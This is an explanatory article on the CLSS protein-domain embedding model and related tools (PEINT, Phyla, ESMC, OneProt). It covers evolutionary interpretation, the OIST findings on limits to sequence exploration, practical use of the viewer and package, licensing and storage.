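Each new residue depends on the whole starting sequence and on the residues already generated, so the model can learn which changes compensate for each other. By training on unaligned sequences from about 14,500 protein families, it also learned how evolution inserts and deletes residues.

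The time *t* is a branch length (a distance along a family tree), not a number of years, according to *PEINT (Protein Evolution IN Time)*, the University of California's description of the invention for potential licensees. Biologists usually measure branch lengths in substitutions per position and need fossils or other dated events to convert them into years.

To test the model, Koehl and colleagues simulated evolution along a family tree, starting from a pea enzyme, carbonic anhydrase, which helps carbon dioxide react with water. The resulting sequences were 40% to 50% identical to any known protein at most. The researchers put 20 of them into *E. coli* that lacked the enzyme, and six restored growth better than a known, partly functional mutant did. They purified one of the new enzymes and confirmed that it also worked faster than the mutant in a test tube.

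This is good evidence that PEINT generates realistic proteins, but it doesn't show that evolution took the simulated path. PEINT also learned from changes within protein families, so it's unlikely to explain how one fold turned into another. But it can represent a sequence of changes with a beginning and an end, which CLSS can't. The difference comes from training, since both models build on ESM2. CLSS's sequence tower started from ESM2, and Toolome's *PEINT*, an entry in a directory of biology software, lists a version of ESM2 as PEINT's backbone.

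Researchers can also train embeddings to reflect ancestry. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* presents Phyla, a model trained on batches of sequences sampled from known evolutionary trees. It compares the sequences in a batch with each other, and the distances between its embeddings are meant to match evolutionary distances. Phyla placed one member of the Lokiarchaeota, a group of archaea, among bacteria and another among archaea. The first has a ribosomal protein that its bacterial neighbours also have, while the second and its archaeal neighbours lack it. The presence or absence of this one protein may have outweighed the other evidence of ancestry, even though Phyla was trained on trees.

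### How far have proteins spread?

There is a more basic problem with reading distances as time. In *Descent from a common ancestor restricts exploration of protein sequence space*, a study from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), Isakova, Streltsova and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the range of workable sequences evolution has tried. They found that each protein family has stayed remarkably close to its starting point.

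Their measure, correlation dimension, describes how quickly the number of pairs of sequences within a distance *r* of each other grows as *r* increases:

*N*(*r*) ∝ *r*<sup>*D*</sup>.

Doubling *r* roughly doubles the number of pairs if the points are spread along a line (*D* = 1) and quadruples it if they are spread over a surface (*D* = 2). The researchers converted *D* into an equivalent number of positions that vary freely among all 20 amino acids. They found between five and eight such positions for families in the Gammaproteobacteria, a group whose common ancestor lived about 1.5 billion years ago. For most families across all bacteria and archaea, they found between 10 and 16, although typical proteins have hundreds of residues.

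Isakova and colleagues then simulated evolution to find the cause. They varied how many amino acids selection allows at each position, the shape of the family tree, and the strength of epistasis, the degree to which the effect of one change depends on the rest of the sequence. They illustrate epistasis with John Maynard Smith's analogy of a word that changes one letter at a time and must remain a word at each step. Replacing O with E turns GONE into GENE, but turns WORD into the meaningless WERD. None of these factors limited the spread as much as starting from a single ancestor. The simulated families reached the theoretical maximum only when the researchers dropped the common ancestor and picked workable sequences at random.

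Proteins have not had enough time to lose the traces of their origin. Isakova and colleagues cite an estimate of about one substitution per position since the last universal common ancestor (LUCA). In their simulations, a protein family needed about nine substitutions per position to spread almost as widely as random sampling would. By the simple formula for matching letters, two lineages that split at LUCA would differ by about two substitutions per position and still match at about 17% of positions.

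Neighbours from the same family on the CLSS map have similar sequences largely because they inherited the same residues, not because only a few sequences work. This supports an evolutionary reading of the map within families.

Isakova and colleagues argue that protein families have spread so little in more than 3 billion years that the half-billion years or so before LUCA was too short for one sequence to diversify into all the proteins LUCA had. They conclude that most of this diversity had no single common ancestor. In the OIST press release *Identifying the limits of protein evolution*, Isakova says the first proteins "couldn't just diverge from mutations of a single first sequence". If that is right, many pairs of lineages from different families on the CLSS map never shared an ancestor, so the distance between them can't correspond to any length of time.

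Isakova and colleagues think early proteins probably formed from smaller pieces, which fits the evidence from shared fragments. If so, two domains could share one piece but otherwise have separate origins, and a single distance between them would combine these different histories.

The argument about LUCA is an extrapolation and could be wrong. The simulations assume that the share of acceptable changes and the strength of epistasis stay the same everywhere, an assumption the researchers call perhaps their most important limitation. Evolution before LUCA may also have been much faster. The finding that modern families have explored little is better supported, because it also appears in measurements of real vertebrate and bacterial sequences.

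A gap between two groups on the CLSS map may contain workable proteins that evolution never reached, or forms that died out or that nobody has sequenced. For DnaA, a protein that starts the copying of DNA in bacteria, Isakova and colleagues estimate that there could be up to 10<sup>36</sup> more workable sequences than one order of bacteria covers. This upper limit is probably too high, but even a tiny fraction of it would be enormous.

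### Tests against known histories

Researchers could begin with protein families whose history is fairly well known. They would build a family tree from the sequences, date some branches using fossils of the species involved, and check whether CLSS distances grow with the time since two domains separated. For CLSS to add anything, its distances would also have to predict that time better than the percentage of matching residues does.

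Tule, Foley and Bodén (2025), in *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?*, ran a similar comparison, without dates, on 114 sets of related proteins. The language models' results generally matched conventional trees, especially for families with few insertions and deletions. The largest version of ESM2 tended to do best, ahead of ESM3. CLSS's parent models, ESM3 and a small ESM2, may therefore not be the best choice for recovering family trees.

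CLSS may also lose some of the relevant information when it averages over residues. *Species phylogenetics using intraprotein residue dependence inferred with protein foundation models* (2026) describes a method that compares a language model's attention patterns at matching positions in two proteins and builds a tree from the differences. Applying this method to ESM2 and comparing the trees with ones built from CLSS embeddings would show how much CLSS loses.

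Simulated evolution would allow a stricter test, because the correct tree is known exactly. *Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry* (Carnevale, 2026) tested two models this way that differ only in the geometry of their embedding space. One uses ordinary Euclidean space. The other, HyperEvoGen, uses hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches grows in a tree. HyperEvoGen recovered the simulated trees better than a standard statistical method by four of five measures, and equally well by the fifth. It also reconstructed ancestral sequences more accurately than the standard method when proteins differed at more than about 30% of positions. The Euclidean model generated equally realistic sequences but recovered the trees less well than HyperEvoGen.

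The result suggests that CLSS's sphere may be a poor shape for recording ancestry. If 100 lineages split from one ancestor at the same time and changed at the same rate, they should all be equally far apart. At most 33 points on CLSS's sphere can be equally far apart, so the model would have to distort some of the distances.

PEINT could simulate protein families for CLSS, and AlphaFold could predict their structures. *Forecasting protein evolution by integrating birth-death population models* describes another simulator, which accounts for the stability of the folded protein. eLife assessed the approach as solid overall, but on five viral proteins the simulator predicted evolution little better than models without selection. Both simulators are better suited to changes within a family than to the origin of new folds.

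The oldest relationships are the hardest to test because no dated tree reaches back that far. ELSI notes that enzymes emerged before LUCA, so comparing genes isn't enough to reconstruct their earliest history. Researchers could instead test whether the map predicts later discoveries by publishing a list of domain pairs that CLSS places close together but ECOD assigns to different X-groups. For comparison, they would make a second list of pairs from different X-groups whose structures are equally similar by TM-score. If CLSS detects common ancestry that structural similarity alone doesn't reveal, biologists who don't know which list a pair came from should find independent evidence of common descent more often for the CLSS pairs.

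## What can a researcher use it for, and what are the alternatives?

CLSS is most useful for finding known domains that resemble a given one and for seeing where a group of domains lies among the rest. Its developers offer a free website for browsing the map and a free Python package for embedding new proteins. Researchers who want to predict a structure, design a protein or explore the billions of unclassified sequences need other models, several of which appeared in 2025 and 2026.

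### The viewer

Anyone with a browser can use the viewer, which shows a t-SNE map of about 1.81 million ECOD domains. As Yanai and colleagues explain, users can search it by domain code, group number or part of a name, such as "lectin". They can also select an area of the map to list the domains in it, with their ECOD groups and map coordinates, and download the list as a CSV file. The page's web address records the selection, so users can share a view by sending a link.

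A biologist who studies lectins could search the map for domains from other X-groups that lie among the lectins and download the list. The map can suggest candidates but can't confirm them, because two domains that are close together on it may not be each other's nearest neighbours in 32 dimensions. A dense patch may also just be one protein whose structure biologists have solved many times, because the viewer includes nearly all of ECOD, without the thinning that the researchers applied in their main tests.

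The viewer covers domains from version 292 of the ECOD database, so it lacks the latest additions. ECOD's curators announced version 294.1 on their website, *Evolutionary Classification of Protein Domains*, on 24 March 2026.

### The package and the weights

Researchers need the Python package, clss-model, to place a protein that isn't in the viewer. It installs with one command. PyPI's *recent updates for clss-model* lists ten releases, from 25 September 2025 to version 0.4.0 on 3 April 2026. The package page, *CLSS*, describes example programs for computing embeddings from sequences or structures, turning a user's own files into an interactive map, and repeating the training. The developers also provide the training and validation domains, so another group could retrain the model without certain families and then test it on them.

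Users should check which weights they have. According to the original model page, *CLSS (Contrastive Learning Sequence–Structure)*, the 32-number file that the developers first offered as the default came from a model trained on random fragments. It therefore resembles CLSS-sub more than CLSS-full, the version with the best benchmark scores. Anyone who wants those scores needs the newer CLSS-full file. The later version of the page could confuse users because its description of the training still mentions only fragments, although its file list correctly describes CLSS-full as trained on full sequences.

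### Licences

The CLSS code has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. But embedding a structure also requires ESM3, which has its own terms, and those have changed. Under EvolutionaryScale's *Terms of Use* (2025), the licence for the open version of ESM3 allowed only non-commercial work at non-commercial organisations and forbade users to provide its outputs as a service.

Biohub now hosts ESM3, and its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* gives an MIT licence, which allows commercial use. In late May 2026, a copy of that card showed the MIT licence but still included a request to accept the old non-commercial terms before downloading. A company should therefore get ESM3 from Biohub's current page, rather than from the EvolutionaryScale copy that the original CLSS page points to, and keep a record of the licence.

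Embedding a sequence requires only the sequence tower, not ESM3. The sequence tower started from ESM2, which Meta released under an MIT licence.

### From a protein chain to its neighbours

A biologist looking for relatives of the human signalling protein Src, which has 536 residues, would first cut the chain into domains. ECOD's website can be searched by sequence or by accession number from the Protein Data Bank or the sequence database UniProt. Src has an SH3 domain of about 60 residues (a small barrel that binds proline-rich stretches of other proteins), an SH2 domain of about 100 and a kinase domain of about 250. The biologist would leave out the remaining 120 or so residues, which are tails and linkers.

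For a protein that isn't in ECOD, the biologist could predict the structure and run DPAM2, the program that Schaeffer and colleagues used to cut AlphaFold's predictions into domains. Domain boundaries from other databases can differ from the ECOD boundaries CLSS was trained on. CATH, for instance, splits a kinase domain into its two lobes.

Next, the biologist chooses a model (CLSS-full for whole domains) and embeds each domain from its sequence or structure. Viral proteins need extra care because, according to Biohub, ESM3's developers removed data related to viruses from its training set as a safety measure, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. CLSS's embeddings of viral structures therefore come from a network trained on few viral proteins. Viral domains whose folds also occur in cells may still get reasonable embeddings, but Yanai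 and colleagues don't report accuracy for viruses separately.

Finding neighbours requires a reference set of domains embedded with the same model. The package includes a thinned ECOD set, but it covers only folds with more than 50 domains. A domain from a rare fold would have no true relatives in it, so the full thinned database is a better choice. The search computes the dot product of the SH2 vector with every reference vector and sorts the results. Even for 1.81 million domains, this takes about 58 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

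The search always returns a nearest neighbour, even for a domain unlike anything in the database. For each match, BLAST reports how many equally good ones to expect by chance, but CLSS gives only a distance, and Yanai and colleagues don't propose a cut-off. A biologist can estimate one from labelled domains by measuring how often neighbours at each distance share the query's H-group. A match is worth following up at a distance where 90% do, but probably not where only 10% do.

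The last step is to check the best candidates by structural alignment, for example with TM-align. A high score suggests a shared fold, though not necessarily a common ancestor. For an SH2 domain, the biologist could also look for the arginine that binds the phosphate group in nearly all members of the family. These checks can remove false neighbours but can't recover relatives that CLSS missed, so it makes sense to also run Foldseek or a sensitive sequence search.

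### Why whole chains are a poor input

CLSS averages over residues, so a large domain can drown out a small one. Before CLSS scales the result to length 1, the vector for a whole chain is roughly

*v*<sub>chain</sub> = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> (*L*<sub>*d*</sub>/*L*) *v*<sub>*d*</sub>,

where *L*<sub>*d*</sub> is the number of residues in part *d*, *L* is the length of the chain and *v*<sub>*d*</sub> is the vector that the part would have alone. (The formula is approximate because attention lets each part influence the others.) If the vectors for the four parts of Src are equally long and at right angles to each other, the whole chain compares with them as follows:

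| Part of Src | Residues | Share of the average | Dot product with the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinase domain | 254 | 47% | 0.83 |
| Tails and linkers | 122 | 23% | 0.40 |
| SH2 domain | 98 | 18% | 0.32 |
| SH3 domain | 62 | 12% | 0.20 |

A search with the whole chain would mainly find kinases. Although the tails and linkers have no fixed shape, they would count for more than the SH2 domain. The enzyme SHP2 also contains SH2 domains, but its largest domain is a phosphatase, which removes phosphate groups. Comparing the SH2 domains should reveal what the two proteins have in common, which comparing the whole chains would largely hide.

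### Storage

The small size of CLSS's vectors matters for large databases but makes little difference for a few thousand proteins. The table is based on one vector per domain or protein. The vector lengths for ESMC, Biohub's language model, come from MultiMolecule's *ESMC-6B*. The last column is for a hypothetical database of 6.8 billion proteins, the number of sequences in Biohub's ESM Atlas.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Bytes per vector | 1.81 million domains | 6.8 billion proteins |
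|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLSS | 32 | 128 | 232 MB | 0.9 TB |
| ESMC, 300 million parameters | 960 | 3,840 | 7.0 GB | 26 TB |
| ESM3 | 1,536 | 6,144 | 11.1 GB | 42 TB |
| ESMC, 6 billion parameters | 2,560 | 10,240 | 18.5 GB | 70 TB |

At the larger scale, CLSS's vectors would fit on one ordinary disk, while those of the largest ESMC would need a storage system. CLSS's actual advantage is somewhat smaller, because it needs a vector for each domain and many proteins have two or more domains. Engineers can also compress the longer vectors, usually with some loss of accuracy.

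### Demonstrated and anticipated uses

Yanai and colleagues have shown that researchers can use CLSS to map domains and colour the map by what the domains bind, and to predict a domain's SCOP group from its neighbours. They expect CLSS or similar models to help with searching databases, aligning sequences, engineering proteins and analysing evolutionary trajectories, but they haven't tested these uses.

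Database searching is the use closest to the existing results, since predicting a protein's label from its neighbours is already a small search. A convincing test would use a database of millions of proteins, count how many true relatives CLSS finds before its first mistakes, and compare that count with the counts for Foldseek and BLAST.

CLSS is less suited to alignment, which matches individual residues of one protein with those of another, because it produces a single vector per domain. Programmers could instead use the 480 numbers that the sequence tower computes for each residue before averaging. But the contrastive loss acts only on the average, so training did not directly make these numbers similar for corresponding residues.

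Protein engineers might use CLSS as a quick filter when they want a sequence that folds into a given shape. They could embed the target structure and the candidate sequences, then discard candidates that land far from the target. This would probably catch gross failures but miss the effect of a single bad mutation. PEINT is a more natural choice for studying evolutionary trajectories because it models change over time.

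As of early December 2026, no independent study is known to have used CLSS, though a paper that mentions it only in its methods could easily be missed. Four months is a short time for other groups to adopt a model and publish results. Most of the attention so far has come from news coverage and summaries, such as Base by Base's podcast episode about the article, *Episode 439*.

### Predicting and designing proteins

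Biohub released a much larger set of tools on 27 May 2026: the language model ESMC, the structure predictor ESMFold2 and a database called ESM Atlas. ESMC takes only sequences and handles whole chains of up to about 2,000 residues. Biohub's *ESMC* lists versions with 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters, the largest about 170 times the size of CLSS's sequence tower. The training data include sequences that biologists collected from soil, seawater and other environments without growing the organisms.

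ESMFold2 uses ESMC's output to predict the position of every atom in a protein. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* gives examples of it also predicting how proteins fit together with each other, with DNA or with small molecules. Biohub's researchers ran it in reverse to design proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. In the laboratory, 36% to 88% of the compact designs and 15% to 29% of the designs derived from antibodies bound their target, depending on the target.

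ESM Atlas is closer in purpose to the CLSS viewer. It covers 6.8 billion sequences, nearly 3,800 times as many entries as the viewer, and includes 1.1 billion predicted structures. Biohub's researchers organised it by training sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express ESMC's internal numbers as about 16,000 features, only a few of which are active at once. An automated pipeline compared the features with protein databases and wrote a short description of each feature, so a user can see which ones two proteins share. CLSS shows that two domains are close but not why, because none of the 32 numbers it uses to represent a domain has a known meaning.

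The Atlas has already linked CRISPR proteins, which defend microbes against viruses, with a gene-editing protein from a soil fungus, according to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*. But the outside scientists in that article had reservations. Christine Orengo of University College London said the predictions still need evaluating. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University wanted to know how well ESMFold2 handles proteins very different from known ones, because the first ESMFold was not especially good at them.

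The CLSS viewer has an advantage for a protein from a well-studied family, because it shows the curators' classification next to each domain. The Atlas is the better starting point for an uncharacterised protein from seawater. A biologist could also use both, by taking a predicted structure from the Atlas, cutting it into domains and using CLSS to look for relatives in ECOD. Any error in the predicted structure would carry over into its embedding, so it would be wise to embed the sequence too and check whether the two embeddings fall in the same region.

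It isn't yet known whether CLSS or ESMC is better at finding related proteins. Yanai and colleagues didn't test ESMC, although its developers had announced it in 2024, and Biohub's announcement doesn't compare it with CLSS. ESMC is far larger, but that doesn't necessarily make it better for this task, because CLSS was trained specifically to make distances between embeddings reflect both sequence and structure.

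Biohub released its models under an MIT licence, so cost and licensing are not obstacles. Its free online platform blocks some requests that involve dangerous pathogens and toxins, but researchers with a legitimate need can apply for wider access.

### Other models that combine sequence and structure

Three other recent models use contrastive training, as CLSS does, and two of them accept more kinds of data:

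| Model | Inputs | Main networks | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLSS | sequence, fragment, structure | ESM2 (35 million parameters), ESM3 (1.4 billion) | map and classify domains |
| OneProt | sequence, structure, binding site, text | ESM2 (650 million) and smaller networks, 802 million in all | predict function and study binding sites |
| ProteinAligner | sequence, structure, text | ESM2 (650 million), ESM-IF1 (124 million), a text network | predict function and other properties |
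| ProtAlign | sequence, structure | ESM2, ProteinMPNN | find the structure that belongs to a sequence |

Flöge, Udayakumar and colleagues (2025), in *OneProt*, froze the sequence network and trained the structure networks to match it, the opposite of what CLSS's developers did. They paired every other kind of data with sequences only, yet structures and written descriptions also became aligned with each other, because both were trained to match the same sequences. Pairing everything with sequences makes it easy to add new kinds of data. Flöge and colleagues found that the network for binding sites contributed notably to the model's accuracy, so OneProt may be more useful than CLSS to a chemist looking for places where a drug could attach.

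ProteinAligner, by Zhang and colleagues, also uses sequences as the common reference. It outperformed leading models at predicting protein functions and properties. Models that take text as an input, such as ProteinAligner and ProTrek, can in principle learn that two proteins have the same function even if they look different, which CLSS cannot learn. ProTrek would suit a search that starts from a written description.

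ProtAlign is the closest to CLSS in design, but its published test is much smaller. Ranganath and colleagues trained it on 10,071 sequences and tested it on 215. The correct structure ranked first for 42.7% of the test sequences and in the top five for 99.1%. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the test proteins come from CASF-2016, a collection of 57 proteins with five entries each, some of which the researchers removed as duplicates. A model that always recognised the right protein but chose among its entries at random would rank the correct structure in the top five every time, and first about 27% of the time. ProtAlign ranked it first more often than that, so it can distinguish some entries for the same protein. Ranganath and colleagues compared only versions of their own model, and promised to release the code once a journal or conference accepted the paper.

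Yanai and colleagues tested none of these three models, although they cite OneProt. Published scores can't replace a direct comparison, because each group used different proteins and tasks.

*FlexRibbon* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) learns from sequences and structures together, without contrastive training. The researchers hid some amino acids and added random noise to the atoms' positions, then trained one network to restore both. They report the best results to date on 12 tasks, including designing the surfaces where proteins meet, with especially large gains for heavily mutated proteins. AlphaFold does less well on such proteins because it relies on comparing many related sequences.

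Two more models address other limits of CLSS. *HD-Prot* (2025) represents structures with continuous numbers, because converting them into a fixed alphabet, as ProstT5 does, loses fine detail. *STELLA*, by Xiao, Lin and colleagues, connects protein sequences and structures to a large language model that annotates a protein's function. A biologist who wants to know what an unfamiliar protein does could start with STELLA, then use CLSS to find similar domains whose functions are known from laboratory experiments.
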